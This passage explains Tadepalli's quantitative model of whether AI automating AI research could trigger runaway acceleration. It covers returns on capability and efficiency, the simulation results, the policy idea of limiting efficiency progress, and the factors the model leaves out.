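The return on capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the spread of lengths across 96 METR tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He then counts only the 46% of horizon growth that Whitfill and colleagues attribute to better algorithms, because he assumes a fixed supply of chips.

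With his central values, the return on capability is about 3.5, far above the threshold. The estimate assumes that METR's tasks have the same mix of lengths as real AI research. If real research contains more long projects, or more work that depends on judgement rather than length, longer horizons would automate less of it.

Acceleration requires the return on capability and the return on efficiency to both exceed 1. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published evidence. The return on capability was high enough in 85% of them and the return on efficiency in 56%, but both were high enough in only 49%. In another 37%, slow progress in efficiency was the only obstacle.

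The 49% is the share of draws, from ranges Tadepalli chose, that produced an intelligence explosion. He stresses that it is not the probability of one, and that the underlying data are too weak for a precise probability. The more useful result is that the outcome depends strongly on efficiency. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress led to sustained acceleration, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

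The causes of falling prices therefore matter even to someone who doesn't care what customers pay. Lower profit margins for providers would not let the same chips run more AI researchers. The model would also exclude savings from newer chips, because it holds the stock of hardware fixed. It would include gains from better methods, smaller networks with the same ability and shorter reasoning, since each lets the same hardware do more research.

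Tadepalli concludes from this that a government that wanted to prevent such an acceleration could try to limit progress in efficiency, because it is the weaker of the two conditions. At his central estimate, lowering the return by about 6% would be enough. That figure is uncertain, because the table's estimates of the return range from 0.10 to 1.36. A cap on efficiency would also be difficult to enforce, because outsiders can't measure efficiency well.

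The model also leaves out the full automation of research, which could speed up progress. In the model, an AI that chooses experiments better than any person counts only as a more efficient worker, although several forecasters expect such judgement to matter a great deal.

In Tadepalli's model, compute only runs AI researchers. Of the factors the model omits, the compute needed for experiments could slow progress most. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the compute available for experiments determines how fast algorithms improve. If they are right, a company that doubled its AI researchers without adding chips would mostly have more experiments waiting to run.
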